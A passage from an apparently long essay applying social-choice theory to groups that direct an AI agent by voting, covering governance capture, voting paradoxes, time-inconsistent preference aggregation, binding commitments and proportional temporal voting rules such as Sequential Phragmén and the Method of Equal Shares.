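Compound is a harder case because the Golden Boys bought their tokens on the open market and put their plan to a public vote three times. Their roughly 682,000 tokens lost nearly 7% of their value in the day after they won, a loss of around $2.3 million. Owning the tokens gave them some reason to care about Compound's future, but the loss was far smaller than the $24 million they would have controlled. The start9 protesters in Twitch Plays Pokémon also won as an organised minority, but they gained nothing that would help them win again.

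Proposal 289 looks like an attempt at capture because it would have given the winners votes from the common treasury, which they could have used to defeat any attempt to take those votes back. They instead accepted a revenue-sharing plan that was open to anyone who staked COMP and that members could still vote down. Using a large bloc to press for that plan was ordinary politics, even if the threat behind it was not.

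The same distinction could help protect a fast agent. The agent could act at once on a simple majority when voters could undo the action in the next round. It could require a larger majority and a delay for actions that would give some voters more power or take away others' ability to reverse a decision. A bloc could still win a round in which few others voted, but it would have more difficulty using that win to control the next one.

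## Why votes on single steps can produce a plan nobody wants

The blocs at Compound and Beanstalk won because other people stayed away or had no time to respond. Votes on single steps can also go wrong when everyone votes honestly and nobody is trying to take control. Suppose three people direct a coding agent that maintains a website. They vote separately on whether to add music, animation and a chat window. Each wants only two, because a page with all three would load too slowly.

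| Voter | Music | Animation | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Cleo | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Every feature wins by two votes to one, so the agent builds the slow page that all three people wanted to avoid.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 1998) shows that the winning combination of answers can be the one with the fewest votes. Suppose 13 people vote on the same three features. Three want only music, three want only animation and three want only chat. Of the other four, one wants all three features and three each want a different pair. Each feature loses seven to six, so the agent builds nothing, the only one of the eight combinations that nobody chose.

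*The paradox of multiple elections* also reports a real case from California in which no voter was on the winning side of every proposition. This is less surprising when a ballot is long. If each voter had a 60% chance of siding with the majority on each of 20 unrelated questions, only about one in 27,000 would do so on all of them.

A combination that nobody chose isn't always bad. If the three website questions had been unrelated, each voter would have got their way on two of them, for a total of six. Following Ana's ballot would have given her all three but the others only one each, for a total of five. The combination is bad here because the questions are linked, and each feature is worth having only if one of the others is missing. The steps of a plan usually depend on one another in this way.

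Voting in rounds, as The Board's users do, can prevent this failure. If the agent has already added music and animation when the vote on chat begins, Ben and Cleo can see that the page is full, so they will vote no. The result is Ana's list, but only because the vote on chat came last. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore influence which plan wins.

Seeing earlier results doesn't help when majorities disagree about the options themselves. If the three questions are instead "Is A better than B?", "Is B better than C?" and "Is C better than A?", Ana's answers mean that she ranks the options A, B, C. Ben's mean C, A, B, and Cleo's mean B, C, A. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every option loses to another, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Brams and colleagues prove that their paradox is a more general form of Condorcet's.

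### When a group rejects what its own reasons imply

Suppose an agent should publish an update only if the update is safe and users want it.

| Voter | Is it safe? | Do users want it? | Publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. The agent should publish if the group votes on the reasons, but not if it votes on the action. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

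List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a better voting rule can't remove the problem in general. They consider procedures that accept any consistent set of views from each member, treat all members alike, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition. No such procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of answers. A group can avoid the problem by dropping one of these conditions, for example by voting only on the reasons and letting the agent work out what follows from them.

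Because of the dilemma, any group that votes on both goals and actions can adopt a goal and later reject the steps it requires, even though no member has contradicted themselves. The Board's voters may have done something similar when they asked for a simpler site and later brought back its decorations, since a majority can want a simple page in general and still like each decoration.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, shows that the dilemma disappears if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's answers are then the same as those of the person in the middle, so they are as consistent as that person's. Ana, Ben and Cleo can't form such a line. Their answers on safety and on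 what users want would require Ana to stand in the middle, but then Ben and Cleo, who both oppose publishing, would be on opposite sides of her.

### Members who differ in patience

A group can also reverse its own plans because some members are more patient than others. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each day of waiting. Someone with a discount factor of 0.8 values 10 points tomorrow as much as 8 points today. People whose discount factor stays the same are time consistent, which means that if they plan to wait for a larger reward, they will still want to wait when the day comes.

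In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They share every reward and choose the option with the higher sum of their two valuations.

| When they could have the smaller reward | Value of 10 points then | Value of 15 points a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 + 10 = 20 | 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 |
| Tomorrow | 5 + 8 = 13 | 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 |

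The couple would take 10 points today rather than wait for 15. If both rewards are a day further away, they plan to wait. But when tomorrow comes, they face the choice in the first row and take the 10 points, even though neither has changed their mind or learned anything new.

This happens because Constantine cares very little about distant rewards, so Patience has more influence over plans for the future. Together they act as if their discount factor were 0.65 between today and tomorrow, 0.68 for the following day and 0.72 for the day after that, rising towards her 0.8. Waiting for 15 points instead of taking 10 makes sense only if the factor is above 0.67. The couple is therefore always impatient today but plans to be patient later.

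Jackson and Yariv prove that other ways of combining utilities have the same problem. A method is Pareto efficient if it never rejects a plan that everyone prefers, and dictatorial if it follows only one person's preferences. If people have different discount factors, every method that is Pareto efficient and not dictatorial is time inconsistent.

Using the group's average discount factor would be consistent, but it can reject a plan that everyone wants. Suppose one person cares only about today (a discount factor of 0) and another values all days equally (a factor of 1). They can have a level plan of 10 points on each of three days, or an uneven plan of 11, then 4, then 16. Both prefer the uneven plan, the impatient person by 11 to 10 and the patient person by 31 to 30. A planner who uses the average factor of 0.5 values the uneven plan at 17 and the level plan at 17.5, and so chooses the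 level plan against both people's wishes. Jackson and Yariv's proof builds a similar pair of plans for any discount factor that doesn't belong to a member of the group.

### How people choose for a group

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people make such choices for others. They asked 60 people to act as planners and choose between two sets of payments for a group of three. The members had different discount factors, and the planners saw what each option was worth to each member. In one pair of options, the earlier reward was worth 105 to each of two members, and the later reward was worth 32 to one and 144 to the other. The third member received the same either way. Delaying both rewards reduced these values to 21 and 95 for the earlier reward, and to 6 and 130 for the later one. For these two members combined, the earlier reward was worth more at first (210 against 176), but the later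 one was worth more after the delay (136 against 116).

Across three such comparisons, 75% of the planners were present-biased, meaning they favoured the earlier reward more when it was immediate. Only one of the 60 was time consistent. Someone choosing at random would have been consistent in all three comparisons one time in eight, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the pattern.

However, nobody in this experiment had to wait for a reward or reverse a real plan, and the planners decided alone. Anyone who just added up the payments would have looked present-biased. The result mainly shows that people give considerable weight to the total payment when they choose for others.

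Experiments with real groups are more encouraging. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, reviews one by Denant-Boemont and colleagues in which groups of five decided by majority vote. The groups made the patient choice 80.6% of the time, compared with 42.3% for individuals, and their choices were more consistent over time. Pakhnin cautions that this doesn't test the theory directly, because the group members exchanged information. The theory assumes that preferences stay fixed, but discussion can change them.

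### Consistency requires a memory

Jackson and Yariv's theorem assumes that the group keeps each member's weight the same every day. As Pakhnin explains, a group can stay consistent if it instead multiplies each person's weight by their discount factor every day. If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, Constantine's share falls to 38% after one day and to less than 1% after ten. They would then stick to their plan to wait, but he would soon have almost no say.

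Jackson and Yariv's sense of "dictatorial" is also broader than the everyday one. It includes a rule that always follows the member with the middle discount factor, because that rule ignores everyone else's preferences. No one is permanently in charge under such a rule, because a different group would have a different middle member.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the problem to software agents. In a Markov decision process, the reward for an action depends only on the current state and that action. Pitis describes an agent that adds the values of two objectives, work and play. Each step of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and each step of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

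| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore decides to play once and then work. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The proof requires the combined preferences to meet the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The agent must also be indifferent between two plans that are equally good by every objective, and its preferences today about tomorrow's action must match the ones it will have tomorrow. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no combination that uses only the present state meets all these conditions.

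The agent can meet them if it keeps track of what it has done. After one step of play, it multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. Starting work is then worth 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The software has to store only one extra number for each objective, or for each principal if the objectives belong to different principals. A vote that starts afresh every round doesn't keep these numbers.

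A serious drawback of this kind of consistency is that the preferences people had at the start decide everything that follows. Pitis suggests resetting the weights after a fixed number of steps or letting old weights fade. In one example, the agent's preferences change during the first ten steps, and it comes to prefer occasional breaks to constant play. If it carries over 90% of the old weights at each step, the plan is worth 3.105 by the original preferences, close to the maximum of 3.200, and the agent still adopts the new pattern of breaks later. If it carries over nothing, the plan is worth only 2.635.

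### Voting once on the whole plan

Holding one vote on a complete plan for the agent to carry out may not solve this problem, because majorities can form a cycle among plans just as they can among single options. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters, whose discount factors are 0, 0.5 and 1. The table shows what each plan is worth to them.

| Points on days 1, 2 and 3 | Factor of 0 | Factor of 0.5 | Factor of 1 |
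|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The least patient and most patient voters prefer the plan 11, 4, 16 to the level plan. The two less patient voters prefer 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16. The two more patient voters then prefer the level plan to 12, 4, 13, which completes the cycle. Jackson and Yariv prove that if nothing limits which plans people can propose, majority voting produces such cycles whenever there are at least three voters and no majority shares a discount factor.

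Voting step by step can work better. Pakhnin describes a model in which a group decides each round what share of a common stock to use. Suppose the stock is 100 credits for three rounds, each extra credit spent in a round is worth less than the one before, and the voters' discount factors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In the first round they want to spend 81%, 57% and 41% of the stock, and 57% wins because one majority wants to spend at least that much and another wants to spend no more. In the second round they want to spend 83%, 67% and 56% of what remains, and 67% wins. In the last round they spend the rest. The group spends about 57, 29 and 14 credits, which is what the middle voter would have chosen alone.

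Votes on single steps therefore form a coherent plan, but a vote on whole plans would have no stable winner, because the least and most patient voters would vote together for a plan that spends more in the first and last rounds and less in the middle.

The result depends on voters differing only in patience and correctly foreseeing later votes, and on how the question is worded. If people vote on a number of credits and assume future spending is fixed, they all choose whatever is left over. Voting on a share lets them choose between spending now and saving for later.

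### Why a binding vote may not settle anything

Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016), in *Collective Commitment*, ask when a group would gain from being able to bind itself to a plan. In their basic model, an odd number of voters all vote in each of a fixed number of rounds, choosing between two options by majority. Chance can affect what happens between rounds. Voters care about the final outcome, are never indifferent between the two options, and correctly predict how later votes will go. Under these assumptions, voting step by step has exactly one result, called *Z* here.

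The first theorem shows that if a majority prefers some other plan to *Z*, that plan and *Z* belong to a Condorcet cycle. It also shows that if one plan beats every other plan, it leads to the same outcomes as *Z*. So in this model, a vote on whole plans either leaves the outcomes unchanged or has no stable winner.

The proof turns any other plan, *Y*, into *Z* one action at a time. It starts with the last round in which the two plans differ and replaces *Y*'s action there with the one that the majority would choose at that point. A majority prefers the changed plan to the previous one, because the two differ only in that action. The proof then does the same for each earlier difference, working back to the first round. Each new plan beats the one before it, and the last plan in the series is *Z*. If a majority also prefers *Y* to *Z*, the series forms a cycle.

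Roessler and colleagues illustrate this with a moderate reform that might lead to a radical one. Their numbers would also fit a website whose voters must decide whether an agent should repair the old design. The repairs have an even chance of making a complete redesign possible. If they do, the voters then decide whether to go ahead with it. Three equal-sized groups, A, B and C, value repairs alone at 1, 2 and −2. They value a redesign at −2, 3 and 1, and doing nothing at 0. The table shows what each plan is worth to them on average.

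| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, but never redesign | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Repair, then redesign if possible | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the groups vote step by step, B and C will approve a redesign whenever one is possible. Group A expects this and joins C in voting against the repairs. The agent does nothing, although both other plans have a higher total value.

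A binding vote on the three plans doesn't solve this. Groups A and B prefer repairs alone to doing nothing. Groups B and C prefer the plan that allows a redesign to repairs alone. Groups A and C prefer doing nothing to the plan that allows a redesign. If the groups vote between two plans and then between the winner and the third, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

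The agent could investigate whether a redesign is possible before anyone votes on repairs. A majority would then approve the full redesign if it was possible and repairs if it wasn't. On average, these outcomes are worth exactly as much to each group as the plan that allows a redesign, so A and C would vote against the investigation.

Step-by-step voting can even lead to a result that every voter likes less than another available plan. Roessler and colleagues describe an economics department that has a known candidate for a job and could invite a newcomer to visit. If the newcomer visits and the department then hires the known candidate, everyone gains 1. Without a visit, everyone gets 0. During the visit, the department will learn whether the newcomer works on macroeconomics or labour economics. One third of the department gains 2 from hiring a macroeconomist but loses 3 from hiring a labour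 economist, another third has the opposite preferences, and the rest gain 2 from hiring the newcomer in either case.

After the visit, a majority will always want to hire the newcomer. If both fields are equally likely, the two groups that care about the field each expect to lose 0.5, so together they block the visit. Everyone would have preferred holding the visit and then hiring the known candidate to cancelling the visit. But if the department could vote on whole plans, a majority would reject that one too, and choose to hire the newcomer only if she turned out to be a labour economist. A different majority would rather hire her whatever her field, and yet another would rather cancel the visit than do that.

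The theorem is less discouraging for crowds that don't think ahead. Voters who look only at the next step may never reach *Z*, even when it beats every other plan. Voting on whole plans could be an improvement for them, because it would make them consider where each step leads. The players of Twitch Plays Pokémon often had trouble predicting where their character would be in 25 seconds, so they probably couldn't have foreseen a long series of votes.

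### When it helps to commit

Roessler and colleagues prove that the theorem applies whenever the voting arrangement is "power consistent", even if some decisions need a larger majority or some voters have a veto. An arrangement is power consistent if, for any two plans that differ in only one step, the people who could decide that step when it arrived can also decide between the two plans in advance. When this condition fails, committing to a plan can bring a clear gain, at least for those who make the commitment.

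One such case is a minority that expects to gain power. At Compound, members could have agreed beforehand that nobody may vote with tokens from the treasury. That commitment would have prevented the Golden Boys from using one victory to win later votes.

A commitment can also take power from people with a fair claim to it. If this year's users lock in an agent's plan for ten years, the commitment looks valuable only because the vote leaves out people who will join later and have to live with the plan.

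A group can also make commitment work by excluding some plans. Roessler and colleagues adapt an example by the economists Fernandez and Rodrik, in which three equal groups consider a reform that can last one or two periods. Suppose starting the reform costs each group 4. One group, chosen at random, then gains 11 per period, and the other two each lose 2 per period. On average, each group gains 0.67 if the reform lasts both periods and loses 1.67 if it lasts only one. But the two losing groups would end the reform after the first period, so without a commitment nobody votes to begin.

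Committing to the reform for both periods would help everyone, but two groups can do better by agreeing to stop it if the third group turns out to be the winner. This raises their average gain from 0.67 to 1.33. Other pairs can make similar deals, which leads to a cycle. If the rules forbid plans that single out one of several groups in the same position, committing to the reform for both periods beats every remaining plan. This works here because the groups start out identical, which is rarely true of an agent's principals.

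A later vote can also undo any commitment. Roessler and colleagues quote the economists Tabellini and Alesina, who noted that if a simple majority can cancel a budget rule, later majorities will do so. On OpenChaos, where voters can change even the voting rules, a promise to finish a plan would last only until voters passed a proposal to abandon it. To prevent this, the software would have to block such proposals for a fixed time or require a larger majority to pass them.

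### Real disagreement or changing turnout?

The failures these theorems describe can happen even when everyone votes in every round, as Ana, Ben and Cleo did on every feature. In Legion's example, however, the robot swerved between two routes round an obstacle because the set of people voting changed, so full turnout would have stopped the swerving.

The two kinds of failure can look the same in a list of results. Suppose 60 people vote in each of two rounds. A plan for a simpler website wins the first by 35 to 25, and a plan for a more decorated one wins the second by 33 to 27. If 30 people voted both times and none of them switched sides, the result changed because different people voted. If many of them switched, they may have done so because of new information, impatience or a link between the two questions. Researchers can tell the difference only if they can match each person's ballots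 across rounds.

The logs of Twitch Plays Pokémon show that few people moved from supporting anarchy to supporting democracy, so changes in turnout explain most of the switches between the two modes. It is harder to explain why the 1999 chess team mixed two endgame plans. The coaches disagreed and the votes were close, but the published percentages don't show whether the same people voted on each move.

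Changing turnout has some fairly simple remedies. The software can keep each person's last vote for a goal or route in force until they change it, though a vote for a single move soon goes out of date. The group can also commit to a plan for several rounds. This works better against changing turnout than against real disagreement, because different people would have voted in later rounds than in the first.

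If a very large crowd splits 51 to 49 between the two routes round the obstacle, four separate votes by 101 random members will usually mix steps from both. A single binding vote on the whole route would prevent this, though it would pick the less popular route about 42% of the time. When opinion is so evenly divided, picking the less popular route matters much less than hitting the obstacle. But if few people take part in the binding vote, an organised group could lock in its own plan for all four rounds.

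When people really disagree, a vote needs a limit on the choices to produce a winner. Pakhnin describes Beck's proposal that each person nominate their favorite plan and the group vote only on those plans. If people differ only in their patience, the plan nominated by the person with median patience beats all the others. It wins because nobody nominates the compromise that the least and most patient people would both prefer to it.

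## Sharing control fairly over many rounds

When people disagree about the plan itself, some of them must lose each vote, but the same people don't have to lose every time. Suppose ten users direct a coding agent for ten rounds. Six always want one thing and four always want another. If the most popular request wins each time, the four lose all ten rounds.

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study this problem in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, using a model called temporal voting. The same voters pick one option per round from a list that may change. Each voter casts an approval ballot naming every option they would accept. A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which the group picked something they approved. In the example, majority rule gives six users a satisfaction of 10 and the other four users 0. Proportionality would give the group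 of six its choice in six rounds and the group of four its choice in the other four.

### Giving more weight to people who have lost

In 2020 the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced perpetual voting, in which each decision depends on earlier results as well as the current ballots. Perpetual voting usually gives more weight to people who have been losing, whereas Legion lowered the weight of workers who disagreed with the crowd.

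Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, describe a rule called Perpetual PAV, which sets each voter's weight to

weight = 1 / (1 + rounds won so far)

The option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. The six users start with a total weight of 6 and the four with 4, so the six win the first round. Their total then falls to 3, and the four win the second. After ten rounds, the six have won six times and the four have won four.

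Under another rule, Perpetual Reset, a voter's weight rises by one after each loss and returns to 1 after a win. With ten voters, nobody can lose more than 17 rounds in a row. Perpetual PAV has no such limit, because someone with many early wins can then lose for a very long time. But Perpetual Reset isn't proportional. In the example, the two groups would alternate, so the four would win half the rounds.

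Lackner and Maly also consider whether unanimous decisions should affect other decisions. If they do, someone could change the result of a disputed round by first adding questions on which everyone agrees. Lackner's more complicated rule, Perpetual Consensus, prevents this, limits losing streaks and is proportional in simple cases like this one.

These rules are partly meant to stop people from dropping out because they always lose, but a proof about how many rounds people win can't show that they will keep voting.

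### A proportional rule, step by step

One of the rules that Chandak and colleagues analyse, Sequential Phragmén, adapts a method proposed in 1894 for electing Sweden's parliament. Each decision creates a "load" of 1, which the software divides among people who approved the winning option. Everyone starts with a load of 0. In each round, the software calculates a level for each option *c*:

*s_c* = min over *S* of (total load of *S* + 1) / |*S*|

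Here *S* is any group of people who approve *c*, and |*S*| is its size. The level is the load each member of *S* would have if the group took on the new unit and shared its total load equally. Taking the minimum over these groups leaves out supporters whose load is already high. The option with the lowest level wins, and the members of its group *S* all move to that level.

In the example, a win for the six users adds 1/6 to each of their loads, and a win for the four adds 1/4 to each of theirs. In the table, ties go to the six.

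| Round | Level if the six win | Level if the four win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | six |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | four |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | six |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | six (tie) |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | four |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | six |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.75 | four |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | six |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | six (tie) |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.00 | four |

The six win six rounds, the four win four, and everyone finishes with a load of 1.

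The Method of Equal Shares reaches the same totals in a different order. Each voter gets a budget of 1, and with ten voters and ten rounds, each decision costs 1. The supporters of an option split its price, and the option that costs each supporter least wins. The six pay 1/6 each and the four would pay 1/4 each, so the six win the first six rounds and use up their budgets. The four then win the last four rounds. An agent could follow one plan for much longer under this rule, but the four would get nothing if the project stopped after six rounds.

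### What a group is entitled to

Most groups are less clear-cut than the six and the four, since their members may agree in some rounds and not in others. Researchers therefore define proportionality for every possible group of voters. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve at least one option in common. Its entitlement is the number of rounds in which it agrees multiplied by its share of the voters, rounded down. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives an example in which a quarter of the voters agree in twelve rounds, so they are entitled to three.

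Justified representation (JR) requires that if a group is entitled to at least one round, some member approves the result at least once. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires that some member approves the result in as many rounds as the group is entitled to, though the member can differ from round to round. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that a single member approves that many results. Each has a weak version that protects only groups that agree in every round.

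Chandak and colleagues illustrate the difference between PJR and EJR with two people out of four who agree in all eight rounds, so they are entitled to four. Both approve option *a*, one also approves *b*, and the other also approves *c*. Picking *b* twice and *c* twice satisfies PJR, although each person wins only two rounds. EJR requires one of them to win at least four.

The guarantees that a rule can offer depend on how much it can take into account about the future.

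| Information available | Rule | Strongest of these guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Past and present rounds only | Sequential Phragmén | PJR |
| Also the total number of rounds | Method of Equal Shares | weak EJR |
| Every ballot in advance | Proportional Approval Voting | EJR |

The Method of Equal Shares can fail PJR, so it isn't better than Sequential Phragmén in every respect. Nobody knows whether a rule can guarantee weak EJR using only past and present rounds. Elkind and colleagues have proved that no rule can guarantee full EJR without knowing future ballots.

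An example with eight voters and 16 rounds shows how the Method of Equal Shares can fail EJR when future votes are unknown. Five voters always agree. The other three agree with each other for ten rounds, then each want something different. Under the method, the five win the first ten rounds, and each of the other three wins two of the last six. EJR required at least one of the three to win at least three rounds, because they agreed for ten rounds and three eighths of ten is 3.75. Letting the three win some early rounds would have solved this, but the software couldn't know that they would soon disagree.

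A group's entitlement depends on how often its members agree, because a more generous promise can be impossible to keep. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 12 voters and six rounds. In the first round the voters form three blocs of four, and after that all 12 want different things. Two voters are a sixth of the group, so suppose any two who agree even once are promised at least one of the six rounds between them. The first round satisfies one bloc. In each of the other two blocs, at most one person can go without a win, since any two of them agreed in the first round. At least six people therefore each need a separate round, but only five rounds remain.

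Hazon and colleagues show that if voters rank the options instead, no version of EJR can be guaranteed, even when the software has every ballot in advance. They require the guarantee to hold for every cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable options, such as after everyone's first choice or after everyone's second.

Some stronger guarantees for approval ballots are now practical to compute. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) introduces one called FJR+, which also protects groups that only partly agree. Suppose ten people vote in four rounds, and the most popular options among six of them have the support of 4, 3, 3 and 2 of the six. The six could get at most 12 approvals in total. Dividing by the ten voters gives 1.2, so FJR+ requires at least one of the six to win at least one round. Teh's method starts with any sequence of decisions and changes one at a time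 to improve a score. Its worst-case time grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds could make it take more than 32 times as long.

FJR+ suits Teh's opening example, an AI assistant that plans a group's week after everyone has listed the activities they would enjoy each day. It doesn't suit an agent like The Board's, because what that agent can do on Friday depends on what it builds on Thursday. PJR is a more realistic guarantee for such an agent.

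### Hiding support to save influence

Rules that compensate people for losing give them a reason to pretend to have lost. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all want an agent to fix the same bug, and in the next round each will want a different feature. If they vote honestly under Sequential Phragmén, each takes on a load of 1/3 and the second round is a three-way tie. If Cleo instead votes for something else in the first round, the fix still wins, but Ana and Ben take on 1/2 each and Cleo takes on no load. Her feature then wins the second round. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the rule rewards dishonest votes.

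Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, call this free-riding. They study two large families of rules and prove that the only immune rule is picking the option with the most approvals every round, which is also the rule under which the four users never win.

Free-riding can backfire, however. In one of their examples, five people use a rule that always tries to help whoever has won least. A voter hides support for a sure winner in round two and so wins round three, but this changes the later rounds, and the voter loses rounds four and five. Honest voting would have brought three wins instead of two. In their simulations, free-riders gained more often than they lost, but the risk was significant. Free-riding is also dangerous if several people try it at once. If Ben and Cleo both vote for something else, the bug fix may lose.

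To predict whether free-riding will help, users of an agent would need to know how everyone will vote later, and few would. But a running tally, which Snapshot normally shows, makes a sure winner easy to spot. Hiding the tally until voting closes would make free-riding riskier.

Borodin and Lueger prove that people who care only about the current round can't gain by lying under Sequential Phragmén. If people take turns choosing instead, lying can never help anyone, because a person's ballot matters only on their own turn. As the number of rounds grows, taking turns also comes close to satisfying PJR.

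The sources disagree about whether a rule can be both fully proportional and immune to lying. Borodin and Lueger write that nobody has proved this impossible for temporal voting. Chandak and colleagues say the impossibility follows from an existing proof for the special case in which voters and options never change. Their argument seems sound, since anyone who can gain by lying in the special case can tell the same lie in the general model. Taking turns is not a counterexample, because it can fail even weak JR when there are few rounds.

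Taking turns also works badly for large crowds. At two rounds a day, 10,000 users would need nearly 14 years for everyone to choose once. In simulations by Chandak and colleagues, taking turns gave voters the lowest average satisfaction of all the rules tested. Every saboteur would also get a turn, and nobody could stop them.

A group can also save up influence without lying. If the four users stay away for five rounds, each of the six will have a load of 5/6, and the four will win the next three rounds when they return. They get no more than their share, but they choose when to use it. That could be dangerous in an organisation like Compound, where a bloc could have won enough tokens in a single vote to control later votes.

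### What proportionality costs

Under majority rule, the ten users give 60 approvals to the results over ten rounds, six per round. Under proportional sharing, the group of six gives 36 approvals and the group of four gives 16, for a total of 52, which is 13% fewer.

*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) studies how large this loss can get. In a version of Teh's example with 100 users, ten always want the same thing and each of the other 90 wants something nobody else wants. The table shows the most approvals possible under each guarantee.

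| Rounds | No guarantee | JR | PJR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,190 | 1,900 |

Justified representation (JR) requires every user to win once. Meeting this requirement takes 90 rounds, which is most of a short project but a small part of a long one. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires every user to win once per 100 rounds, so the loss stays at 81% however long the project lasts. The loss is less serious than it sounds, because without a guarantee, ten of the 100 users would make every decision.

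Real preferences overlap more than this. Chandak and colleagues applied several rules to ballots from American elections, treating each race or ballot measure as a round. Proportional Approval Voting made satisfaction more equal among voters, and average satisfaction hardly fell.

Another experiment was closer to training an AI model on feedback from many people. It used answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. One model was trained on the combined answers from 197 countries, and a separate model was trained for each country. The separate models then voted on 100 dilemmas chosen to produce disagreement. The combined model made the same choice as a simple count of the countries' votes in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules produced much more equal satisfaction across countries than either the combined model or the simple count.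 Combining everyone's feedback in one model may therefore have much the same effect as majority rule.

### When taking turns is useless

All these guarantees are based on how many rounds people win. Counting wins makes sense if the value of one result doesn't depend on the others, a property that social choice theorists call separability. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) gives the example of a shopper whose preference for burgers is separable because it doesn't depend on whether she buys buns, but whose preference for buns isn't, because it depends on whether she buys burgers. Voters' opinions on different public issues are often separable, but their opinions on the steps of a plan rarely are.

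Suppose the ten users are steering a robot that will reach an obstacle after four rounds. To avoid it, the robot must be at least three steps to one side by then. Six users prefer left and four prefer right. Under Sequential Phragmén, the first four rounds go left, right, left, left, as in the table for the coding agent. The robot ends up only two steps to the left and hits the obstacle. This result satisfies even EJR, since the six won three rounds and the four won one, but it helps no one. Majority rule would have steered the robot safely past the obstacle.

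Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that decisions are often not completely separable, and suggest that voters can adjust their ballots as they go. This helps the robot, because if the four accept the left-hand route after the first step, everyone votes left for the remaining three rounds and the robot gets past.

But the adjustment makes the count of rounds misleading, because the four appear to have won three rounds out of four even though the robot took the route they didn't want. They also lose their claim to choose the next route. After the first step, each of the six has a load of 1/6 and the four have none. When all ten vote left in the second round, Sequential Phragmén gives the four more of the new load, which brings everyone to 0.2. All ten still have equal loads when the robot reaches the next obstacle, so the six win the first step again. If this continues, the four will win 75%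 of the rounds but never choose a route.

Perpetual Consensus avoids this particular failure because unanimous rounds don't affect disputed ones. Over ten obstacles, the four would choose the route four times, provided everyone accepted each route once the robot had started on it. If either group kept voting for its own side, the robot could still end up in the middle.

Voters could also say how the steps depend on one another. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes conditional approval ballots, which let someone approve one option only if the group also chooses another. A user could approve "right" in the second round only if the robot went right in the first. These ballots become unwieldy for long plans. If the tenth step depends on nine earlier choices between left and right, a complete ballot may have to cover 512 cases for that step alone. Even with these ballots,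 counting each step as a separate win would give the four credit for going along with a route they didn't want.

### Sharing out whole tasks

A simpler solution is to divide control into larger units. If users vote once on the whole route around each obstacle, each round in the table covers one obstacle. The robot goes left around six obstacles and right around four, and gets past them all. For a coding agent, the unit could be a complete feature or a week's work towards one goal. Larger units also avoid some of the reversals that come from voting on a plan again halfway through.

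Small groups wait longer when units are larger. If each unit were a two-week goal, like some in the AI Village, a tenth of the users would be entitled to one goal every 20 weeks. People would also need to keep voting, or at least keep their accounts, for that long. The basic model also counts every unit equally, so a group could receive its full share in minor tasks while others decided the important ones. Chandak and colleagues suggest extending the model to weight decisions by importance.

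Whoever decides which changes to combine into one task also gains power. Suppose five people vote on a task that combines three unrelated changes, and each person supports the task if they like at least two of the changes.

| Voter | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cleo | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dan | no | no | no | no |
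| Eve | no | no | no | no |

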